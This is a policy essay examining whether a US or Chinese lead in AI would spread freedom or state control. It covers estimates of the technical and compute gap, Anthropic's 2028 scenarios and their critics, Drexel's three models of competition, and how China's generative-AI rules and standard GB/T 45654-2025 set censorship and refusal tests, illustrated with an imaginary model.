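# Would a US-led or a China-led AI race produce different governance models? The "freedom versus control" framing examined

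## The United States, China and the idea of an AI race

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Politicians, company leaders and analysts, more often American than Chinese, describe the two countries' rivalry as a race. Many argue that whichever country leads will spread its political system and its way of handling information to everyone who uses its technology. In the usual American version, the "freedom versus control" framing, a US lead would spread freedom and a Chinese lead would spread state control.

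The claim is about AI systems as well as governments, because it assumes that a country's politics can have a lasting influence on an AI system. Whether that can happen depends on how companies build these systems.

### How developers build a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or China's DeepSeek runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behavior depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts these numbers to improve its predictions. Politics can influence the model even at this stage. If censors have removed an event from the websites a developer collects, the model has less text about it to learn from. A developer can also choose texts based on what it expects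 the authorities to accept.

A pretrained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers post-train it by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for producing similar ones. At this stage, a company decides most of how the model behaves with users, including which requests it should refuse.

Post-training can change a model a great deal. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in post-training. Moonshot also measured how well the new model could write working exploits (programs that break into other software) and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing it. A company that can reduce hacking skill this way can plausibly also reduce a model's willingness to discuss a massacre or a president.

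The filters come last. They are separate programs in the company's own website or app that check a user's question or the model's answer, and block or replace what the company does not want to appear.

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Someone who runs a Chinese open-weight model on a computer in Nairobi avoids the Chinese company's filters, but the model keeps whatever pretraining and post-training put into its weights unless the user trains it further to change that. A proprietary model stays on machines that its developer controls or approves, and users reach it only through a service.

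### Who leads in late 2026

American companies have the strongest models that the public can use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on 3 December 2026, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer systems on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 368 points. The top open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323.

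Raschka also converted the scores into time lags by finding the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same level. By that measure Kimi was 93 days behind and Ergo 177. So China trails the overall frontier by about three months but leads the United States by about three months in models that anyone can download. Raschka notes that the method counts only released models. American labs may have reached those scores earlier in private.

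Other measures give longer or shorter gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026), puts the American lead at six to nine months. Wang adds that Chinese engineers stayed close for a while partly through distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one.

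Stanford University's AI Index, however, declared in 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed". Its figures showed Anthropic's top model leading by only 2.7% in March, after models from the two countries had traded the lead several times (Business Today, 2026). Part of the disagreement is over the unit of measurement. A few percentage points on a test can correspond to several months of work, so a gap that looks trivial in points may represent a substantial lead in time. Rankings also change from week to week. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, a different Artificial Analysis index placed it above Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

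The American advantage is much larger in computing power (compute), the specialized chips on which companies train and run models. Wang's essay puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine times. These are national totals and necessarily rough.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, looked at a single site instead. They counted cooling units on satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, then used that figure and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a wide margin of error (36,000 to 141,000). That makes it one of China's largest AI data centers. The world's largest, SpaceX's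 Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, explain much of the difference. Huawei makes its own chips, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. China is far ahead in only one input, electricity. By Wang's count, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States.

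Analysts disagree about which contest counts, so these figures don't settle who is winning. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues that Washington is missing a second race over diffusion, meaning the adoption of a product, rule or practice outside the country it came from. The developers Munga writes about choose models for practical reasons of price, access and agency. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could lose ground to cheaper open ones. If a country gains political influence when others use its models, China's three-month lead in open-weight models may matter more than its three-month lag overall.

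### Where the framing came from

Talk of an AI race predates today's chatbots. China's government published its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017 and made AI central to national strength. The first Trump administration began to speak of "American values" in AI. Emmie Hine, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Center, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* that the phrase served more as a "competitive cudgel" against China than as a worked-out policy.

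The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, published its final report in March 2021. The report presented the competition with China as one of values as well as technology. Joe Biden's administration then issued an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" in 2023, while also tightening the export controls on chips. Hine finds more continuity between Biden and Trump than people usually assume, since both built their AI policy around competing with China.

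By the summer of 2024, both think tanks and companies were using this framing. *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* (Shen and Kessler, 2024), written for the American think tank Third Way, lists six contrasts between the two countries. They include the free market versus "market authoritarianism", the rule of law versus the "rule of state", privacy versus deference to authority, and free speech versus social harmony. In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *The Washington Post* that the world faced a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian vision of AI.

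Chinese companies have produced the best open-weight models while working under censorship. This weakens Shen and Kessler's earlier suspicion that censorship would hold back Chinese innovation. They reasoned that generative AI seemed better suited to an uncensored world. Wang lists chips, a weak economy and fear of the state as the main problems for Chinese labs in 2026.

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Hine counts only three substantive references to China in the text, though the plan plainly treats China as the main competitor. It proposes cutting "onerous regulation" at home and working mainly with allies abroad.

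A few days later the Chinese government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which used very different language. It proposed building a system of AI governance through the United Nations, helping developing countries that want to design and govern their own AI, and coordinating policy and regulation more closely. Hine reads this as a mixture of real conviction and diplomatic strategy, and points out that the "people" whom China says AI should benefit do not seem to include the Uyghurs of Xinjiang, a mostly Muslim minority whom the state subjects to AI-enabled surveillance and detention.

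Neither government behaved quite as its plan would suggest, since each agreed to let the other buy goods that its technology industry uses. Shortly before the Action Plan appeared, Washington announced that Nvidia could again sell its H20 chips to China. This was part of a trade deal in which China eased its limits on exports of rare earths, metals that much of the electronics industry needs. China processes about 90 percent of them.

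The framing has nevertheless grown more explicit. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, with Teddy Tawil, 2026) describes a narrow window in which democracies can pull ahead and build AI in "the free world". Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* rests on the premise that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape its rules and norms.

### Two models, and several kinds of control and freedom

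Arguments that frame the AI race as freedom versus control tend to confuse a country's rules for AI with its rules for speech. A **governance model** is the set of laws, institutions and practices by which a country decides how AI is built and used, and who may object. An **information model** is the way a country decides what people may publish, read and ask, including what an AI system may answer. The two overlap in rules about what a chatbot may say. A duty to test an AI system for dangerous abilities before release belongs only to the governance model, and newspaper censorship belongs only to the information model. A foreign government could therefore copy China's procedures for registering AI services without wanting its censorship, or the reverse.

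The word "control" causes more trouble, because people use it for at least three things.

China strictly controls what people, and now machines, may say. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires AI services to "reflect the core values of socialism". Shen and Kessler judge that the United States has the strongest protections for speech and the press of any nation.

A country with a free press can still watch its citizens closely. In 2013 newspapers, protected by the Constitution, published documents from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, which revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. China's surveillance goes much further. Shen and Kessler describe how the state used the Uyghurs as involuntary subjects to refine its racial profiling technology.

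The third sense of control is safety rules for the technology itself, such as tests before release, limits on who may hold a powerful model, and duties to report accidents. These rules need not restrict anyone's opinions. The European Union, which by 2024 was ahead of the United States in AI legislation, imposes such duties on developers without making chatbots follow a party line. China can be strict about speech and fairly relaxed about the technology. Its regulator polices what a chatbot may answer, yet Moonshot could release the weights of one of the world's strongest models for anyone to download. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their leading systems.

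When an American politician warns that AI regulation would hand the race to a country that stands for control, they are using "control" in two senses. The regulation would usually control the technology, while the fear about China is that it controls speech and people.

"Freedom" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean the freedom of citizens or the freedom of companies. After Deng Xiaoping's market reforms began in 1978, Chinese businesses gained room to trade and grow, and the country went from one of the world's poorest to its second-largest economy. Citizens did not gain a matching right to criticize the Communist Party. The same distinction applies, in a milder form, to the American Action Plan of 2025. Lighter regulation frees a firm that sells a tenant-screening program, but it does little for a renter whom the program wrongly rejects, an error that Shen and Kessler say AI systems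 already make.

The United States and China differ in how safe companies are from their own government. In 2020 the Chinese authorities stopped the stock market launch of Ant Group, a financial technology company, after its founder, Jack Ma, made remarks that displeased Xi Jinping. The crackdown that followed cut the value of China's technology industry by about $1.1 trillion. Wang argues in a Hoover Institution essay that the heads of DeepSeek and other Chinese labs can never forget what the state did to Ma, and that American entrepreneurs have less to fear from Washington. This affects citizens too, because a company that fears the state has a strong reason to restrict its chatbot's answers more than the law requires.

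## The argument that the leading country's politics will spread

The freedom versus control framing packs several claims into one. Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. One country can gain a lasting lead in AI.
2. Other countries adopt the leader's AI systems and its rules for them.
3. Those systems carry the politics of the country that made them.
4. The politics of the United States and China differ as freedom differs from control.

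If all four are true, a US lead spreads freedom and a Chinese lead spreads state control. Few people who use the argument state every step. *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, attributes the danger mostly to adoption, because China can export cheap technology and so move closer to a "techno-authoritarian global order".

Each premise can fail on its own, with a different result. If no country can hold a lead, American and Chinese systems spread side by side, and which one a country uses depends on price, diplomacy and its own preferences. If other countries do not adopt the leader's systems, the leader may grow richer and better armed, but its way of governing does not spread. If AI systems do not carry politics, a government can buy Chinese AI as it buys Chinese steel, without having to change its newspapers or courts. If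 the two countries differ less cleanly than "freedom versus control" suggests, the leader's politics may still spread, but people elsewhere would receive a mixture, and the effect would depend on which parts they got.

The argument also assumes that both countries' politics will stay as they are. Emanuel Prodan's *The Code War* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) quotes Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, who expect AI to "transform the rivals themselves" more than the rivalry between them. If they are right, the winner may not export the politics it had when it entered the race.

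### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, a paper on two scenarios released on 14 May 2026, argues for most of these steps in detail. It starts with computing power. Anthropic writes that Chinese labs have talented researchers and plenty of energy but too few good chips, and that the shortage is getting worse. It cites a forecast that Huawei's output of computing power will fall relative to Nvidia's, from about 1/25 to 1/50 in 2027.

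According to Anthropic, Chinese models stay close to American ones anyway because Chinese labs use two workarounds. The labs get access to American chips, either by using ones smuggled into China or by renting them in foreign data centers. Renting is legal because US export law covers chip sales but not remote access. The labs also distill American models on a large scale. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

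In the first scenario, Washington closes both workarounds. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. American AI runs much of the world economy, and Chinese companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. This lead attracts more partners to the United States, which enlarges the market for American AI and strengthens the lead further. Democracies write the rules. Anthropic also expects more progress with China on AI safety if the United States is well ahead.

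In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. The Chinese state and Chinese companies adopt them quickly. Chinese army hackers break into more foreign infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread, especially in poorer countries, running second-tier models that are cheap and good enough. Authoritarian governments shape the norms.

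Anthropic divides the contest into four fronts:

- intelligence, or who builds the most capable models
- domestic adoption, or who makes the best use of them at home
- global distribution, or whose chips and models the world economy runs on
- resilience, or who stays politically stable while AI upends the economy

The paper ranks intelligence first, partly on the expectation that the best models will attract the most customers. It expresses caution about the word "race", arguing that there is no finish line after which one side has won for good.

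The company wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, remote access and leaks of chipmaking equipment. It also wants penalties for distillation, and perhaps a law that makes the practice clearly illegal. It wants officials to promote exports of American AI before Chinese suppliers take the market.

In the second scenario, China wins customers abroad while its models are still worse than America's, which fits poorly with the idea that others adopt the leader's systems. If a country can spread its systems from second place, a technical lead doesn't explain their adoption, and keeping the United States ahead would not by itself keep Chinese AI out of Nairobi or Jakarta. Anthropic's answer is that China can export older chips only because American ones meet part of its demand at home, so tighter controls on American chips would leave it with less to sell. That may be true, but then a shortage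 of Chinese chips would be the main limit on the spread of Chinese AI, and the superiority of American models would matter much less.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic offers a false choice between two futures. He also thinks that an all-American or all-Chinese chain of chips, software and models hardly exists. For example, the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

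Ding's other main objection is that economies and armies take a long time to adopt new technology. Anthropic says that a military could field a new AI ability "in weeks, not years", but in Ding's research, electricity and other general-purpose technologies took decades to change economies and armies, because organizations had to rebuild themselves around them. China has also been slow at this kind of change, with its businesses using cloud computing at half the American rate. If the pattern holds, a Chinese model that matched the best American one would bring China less than Anthropic fears. Ding's jibe that transformative AI is always two years away is less convincing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly program at all four years ago and now produce most of the leading labs' software.

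Anthropic stands to profit from everything it proposes. Tighter chip controls would slow companies that sell cheaper rivals to Claude, action against distillation would protect Claude from copying, and export promotion would help its sales. The US government is also a customer. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that Claude runs on classified networks through partners such as the data company Palantir. Anthropic published the paper while Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip controls. Ding adds that it is odd for a company that recently paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books to complain about copying.

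When Amodei renewed the call for curbs in September, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted a Chinese technology commentator who attributed the call to fear of competition. Global Times is a state newspaper, so it also has an interest in the dispute. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check its claims, but it does not refute them. Not all American technology companies share that interest, since chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales.

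### Repression without human enforcers

One part of Anthropic's case would hold even if no country adopted another's technology. A dictator needs police to make arrests, censors to read messages and soldiers to fire on crowds, and these people cost money, make mistakes and sometimes refuse orders. Anthropic argues that this dependence on human enforcers has always limited the reach of authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove that limit.

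In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes tools that could replace the enforcers. One system could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. An AI companion could shape the opinions of someone who had used it for years. Armed drones could follow every citizen. A small group of people could run all of this without relying on human enforcers, whose consciences might lead them to refuse.

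People ordered to carry out repression sometimes refuse, but a determined government can get around them if enough other people obey. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. China's leadership jailed him and sent in the army under other commanders. No government has yet tested the stronger claim that machines could also replace the people who obey. In Xinjiang, the Chinese government has used facial recognition, biometric data and intercepted communications alongside large numbers of police and officials.

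Amodei writes that even if several powers held one another in check, each could still repress its own people, as the rival blocs do in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A population without powerful AI of its own would find such a government very hard to overthrow. The argument therefore does not depend on any country exporting its values or on there being a single winner.

It is less clear how a US lead would limit automated repression in China. If the Chinese government already has AI that is good enough for surveillance, a better American model does not take it away. A lead of 12 to 24 months might postpone automated repression by about that long, and by less if surveillance does not need the most capable models. Chip controls fit the problem better because copying a model takes little time, but reading the messages of 1.4 billion people every day would take a great deal of computing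 power. Amodei calls a ban on selling chips and chipmaking tools to the Chinese Communist Party perhaps the most important step. He also hopes that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, partly by using intelligence services to weaken them from inside.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Amodei's argument strange because he concedes that the Chinese people would suffer most from their government's AI, yet gives this as one reason for helping the US government with new weapons. Amodei also fears that a country with a large enough advantage could conquer or coerce others, which partly answers the critique. But in that case China's politics would spread by force, and the values in a chatbot would have little to do with it.

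The mechanism isn't specific to China, either. Amodei's list of worries puts democracies that are strong in AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, and also includes AI companies. He writes that tools needing so few operators could get around the safeguards that keep armies and intelligence services from turning on their own citizens.

### Drexel's three models

Anthropic's scenarios rest on the assumption that the technical lead determines whose norms prevail. Bill Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) that American policymakers rely on that assumption far too much. Drexel, who is not sympathetic to Beijing, describes three ways the rivalry could determine AI's values.

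He calls the most popular one "breakaway dominance." One country gets so far ahead that its power grows in every field, and its values spread without anyone planning it. The precedent is Britain, whose law, language and institutions spread around the world thanks to its steam engines and mechanized looms. On this view, all the United States needs to do for freedom is move faster than China.

Under the model of **encoded values**, a technology carries political or moral preferences because of how people designed or trained it, whether or not they meant it to. Drexel's oldest example is the Roman aqueduct, which supplied public fountains first, then public baths, and private homes last. A country can spread its values this way without having the best technology, if it builds them in and finds users. Drexel thinks China does so deliberately and the United States hardly at all. Although he wants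 the United States to win, he even argues that American AI may erode American values more than it supports them, through deepfakes, political microtargeting and the amplification of extreme content. That argument complicates the freedom versus control framing.

The remaining model is the emergent control regime, a set of shared rules that rivals build up over time because each finds them useful. In 1945 nobody could have predicted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the test bans or the International Atomic Energy Agency. President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 helped bring about the agency, made the United States look like the responsible superpower, and pushed the Soviet Union into an expensive contest to build reactors for other countries. A country can bring its values into such a regime by drafting rules that the others can accept. It does not need a lasting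 lead to do this, although a strong position helps in negotiations.

Drexel expects all three to operate, in different areas of AI. He worries that Washington will concentrate on breakaway dominance and end up in a world full of cheap, authoritarian AI that outsells slightly better American products. He recommends a presidential council or congressional commission to work out what democratic AI would be for.

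His emphasis has shifted. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), his longer report for the Center for a New American Security, urged the United States to pursue "decisive technical superiority" and rated the prospects for cooperation with China as medium-low at best. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want a decisive lead and doubt that it will come, but a government with limited attention would act differently on each.

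### Whether a lead can last

Drexel gives two reasons for doubting that either country will pull far ahead. Chinese labs are only months behind American ones while spending a fraction as much, and even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

Measurements from 2026 mostly support him on the length of the lead. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's figure is probably the better guide, even though CAISI is part of one of the competing governments, because it chose its tests before it knew the results and included some that are not public, so a developer could not easily have trained a model to pass them.

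Narrower comparisons give similar numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models lagged the best proprietary ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. In hacking ability, the leading open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. Sources disagree about the trend. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that the lag could grow to nine months.

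American companies' higher spending has not given them much of a lead so far. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made the model that is half a year behind in hacking. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, calls it "a bit off-putting" that American companies with so many more resources can't seem to pull further ahead.

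These figures show that American companies have stayed ahead for years, so a country can keep a lead. But their lead has averaged only seven months, and it is hard to see how such a small lead would persuade another country to copy the leader's laws. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a marginal advantage would turn into domination.

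The nuclear case is stronger evidence than Drexel makes it. Between 1945 and 1949, while only the United States had the bomb, communist governments backed by Moscow took power across much of Eastern Europe. Even a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon did not stop a rival from spreading its system to neighboring countries. But Soviet spies inside the American project helped shorten that monopoly, and Anthropic could fairly say that its proposals on smuggling and distillation are meant to prevent the modern equivalent.

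The main reply to Drexel is that AI, unlike a bomb, can help design a better version of itself. Amodei warns of a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of models builds the next and the current leader becomes very hard to catch. Drexel answers that even many optimistic researchers increasingly doubt such a takeoff. That claim was already shaky in June 2026, when AI was writing most of the code at the companies that build it.

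How far self-improvement would widen the lead depends on what else the leader has. Suppose two labs improve along the same curve, each moving faster as its models get better, and one starts six months behind. The follower then reaches every point on the curve six months after the leader, however steep the curve becomes. Self-improvement alone does not lengthen the delay, but it does make the delay matter more. For example, a follower six months behind has about 70% of the leader's level in some ability if that ability doubles every year, but only 25% if it doubles every three months.

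To lengthen the delay itself, the leader needs a further advantage, such as more chips to run its AI researchers or a way to stop the follower from copying. This is why Anthropic's hope of a 12 to 24 month lead depends so heavily on compute. It argues that labs with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods. In September 2026 Amodei made a similar case in an essay that also urged the AI industry to slow itself down. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Amodei thought his measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a line that Global Times quoted with disapproval.

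The United States has an advantage in chips, so a large lead by 2028 is more plausible than it would seem from the record since 2023. The gap between released American and Chinese models had not clearly widened by early December 2026. A lead that came from AI-driven research might appear first inside the labs, where outsiders cannot measure it.

### What happened to the internet

The history of the internet complicates the premise that systems carry their makers' politics. Drexel writes that American engineers designed the internet on libertarian lines, with open protocols, no center and resistance to control. China connected to the same network and built the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, along with tools for watching and censoring people at home. American companies meanwhile supported China's technological ambitions. Drexel concludes that a technology does not establish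 or preserve values by itself.

ChinAI quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who use the same history to argue against the fear of China. American officials once believed that the internet would spread democracy wherever it went, but it failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran. Yoo and Mueller see no more reason to believe that Chinese infrastructure will spread repression to governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism.

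Drexel draws almost the opposite lesson. He thinks the United States lost the contest over the internet because it made declarations about digital rights instead of using its influence over China's network and restraining its own companies. He agrees with Yoo and Mueller that a determined government can remake a foreign technology, but they disagree about governments that have no firm plan. Yoo and Mueller expect such governments to keep their own politics whatever technology they buy, while Drexel fears that ready-made surveillance and censorship tools will help shape how they govern.

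Some differences between AI and the internet support this argument, and others weaken it. A network protocol carries messages whatever they say, but a chatbot writes them, so its developer can influence what millions of people read without blocking anything. This makes it more plausible that AI encodes values than that the internet did. But people can also alter an open-weight model. Perplexity, for example, offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that had been post-trained further to remove its censorship. China altered the internet in roughly the same way, but on a larger scale and to add censorship.

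Perplexity, an AI company, has the skill and the motive to modify the model. A school or ministry that downloads the same model may have neither, and will probably use it unchanged. The premise is therefore more plausible for adopters like these, and it also depends on what a model's developers have put into it.

### How likely the whole argument is

Someone can find each of the four premises fairly convincing and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. If, for illustration, each premise has a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%.

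The actual premises are not independent, so this is only a starting point. Four claims that each have a 70% chance of being true could have anywhere from a zero to a 70% chance of all being true, depending on how they are related. Some relationships raise the figure: if one country had an overwhelming lead, others could hardly do without its products, so adoption would be more likely. If the lead has a 70% chance, adoption has an 85% chance once the lead exists, and the last two premises have an 80% chance each, the chance that all four are true is about 38%.

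Other connections between the premises lower the combined probability, because the measures that protect a lead can drive customers away. In 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips and placed many allies in the second. R Street Institute describes a diplomatic backlash and says governments began looking for alternatives to American suppliers. If a lead protected this way cut the chance of adoption to 50%, and the other three premises stayed at 70%, the probability that all four hold would be about 17%.

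None of these figures is the probability that state control spreads. State control could spread even if the argument fails, because governments might imitate China without buying anything from it, or several countries might adopt automated repression independently.

A risk can be worth acting on even if it is unlikely, which is why people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. Dictatorships have so far ended sooner or later, through defeat, revolt or the death of a ruler, and much of the case for action rests on the possibility that AI could prevent this. Amodei writes of "potentially permanent" repression. If he is right, every later generation could suffer under it, and cutting the chance from, say, 5% to 4% could be worth a large and certain sacrifice now.

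By the same reasoning, a measure passes the test only if it lowers the chance of permanent repression by more than it raises the chance of another irreversible disaster, such as an accident with an AI system a company rushed to build. The reasoning also applies to the US government. Amodei proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and ending the government's bulk purchases of Americans' personal data. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he also proposes an international taboo on mass surveillance with powerful AI, which would protect people whichever country was ahead.

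## How China's rules control what AI systems may say

Before a Chinese company can offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China, it must satisfy government rules on what the chatbot may say about politics and on the text used to train it. The main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August.

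### What the Interim Measures require

Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, and freedom and democracy as the Communist Party understands them. It forbids content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same clause covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". The rest of Article 4 contains requirements that a democracy might also impose. Providers must prevent discrimination, respect copyright and privacy, and work to make their services more accurate.

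The political terms can be read broadly. A call for armed revolt is easy to recognize, but an official could decide that an accurate answer about the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward harms "the nation's image."

Article 9 gives these limits much of their force by making the provider responsible as a producer of online content. A company that blames the AI for writing a forbidden answer, or a user for provoking it, therefore has a weak excuse.

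Under Article 17, providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The final rules do not define this phrase, but it easily covers a chatbot that anyone can question about the news. The April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply for an assessment before serving the public (Library of Congress, 2023).

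Article 21 mostly relies on penalties in older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn a company, criticize it publicly or order it to fix the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or if the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The worst cases can lead to criminal charges.

### How a technical standard turns the law into tests

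Nobody can measure loyalty to socialist values directly, so engineers need concrete criteria. In February 2024 a national standards committee set these out in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which specifies lists, sample sizes and pass marks. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped to draft the new standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

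The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies are not strictly obliged to follow. But its stated purpose is to support filing and testing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get a chatbot approved.

The standard lists 31 risks, which apply both to training data and to what the model produces:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, extremism, obscenity, false and harmful information |
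| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | defamation, invasion of privacy, unauthorized use of someone's likeness |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or counseling |

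Only three of the 31 are explicitly political: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism or instability. "False and harmful information" and a catch-all for other illegal content can also be political, depending on who interprets them.

However, the first group gets the most attention. Each of its risks needs at least 200 keywords in the company's library, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination and no set minimum for the rest. The library must hold at least 10,000 keywords, and the company must update it at least once a week.

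### One imaginary model takes the tests

Suppose a company in Chengdu wants to collect text from an online encyclopedia and a discussion forum for a model it is building. It must first sample both sources. If more than 5% of a source's content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning that it falls under one of the first 29 risks, the company may not collect from that source.

The company samples 1,000 pages from each. It flags 12 pages of the encyclopedia (1.2%) and 80 pages of the forum (8%). The company can use the encyclopedia but must sample it again after collection. It cannot use any of the forum, including the 920 harmless pages about recipes and car repairs. A site where people argue freely about politics is more likely to fail, so the rule can remove ordinary conversation along with dissent. Heron may also learn from foreign text, but only in a "reasonable" combination with domestic text,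 and the standard gives no ratio.

The company then filters everything it has collected and checks the result in two ways. Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be clean, so a sample of 4,000 can include up to 160 bad ones. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean. If Heron has 100 million documents and the software checks 10 million, the data passes only if no more than 200,000 are flagged.

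After training, the company tests what Heron writes. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. It draws 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 900 answers must contain none of the risks. The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's original output, before any further processing, so the company has to change the model itself rather than just put a filter in front of an uncensored one.

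To test refusals, the company next writes at least 500 questions that Heron should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then draws 300 from each set. Heron must refuse at least 95% of the first sample (285 questions) and no more than 5% of the second (15 questions).

On the first attempt, Heron refuses 291 of the questions it should refuse, which is enough to pass that part of the test. But it fails the other part because it also refuses 36, or 12%, of the questions it should answer. The company cannot fix this by making Heron avoid politics, because the questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". It trains Heron to answer more of the questions it should, and on the second attempt Heron refuses only nine of them and passes.

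Those answers still must not harm the national image or undermine social stability, so the safest way to answer a question about the political system is to repeat the official account. The limit on refusals gives users some protection, because a company cannot block every awkward subject. But it also gives the company a reason to replace refusals with approved content, which is harder for users to notice.

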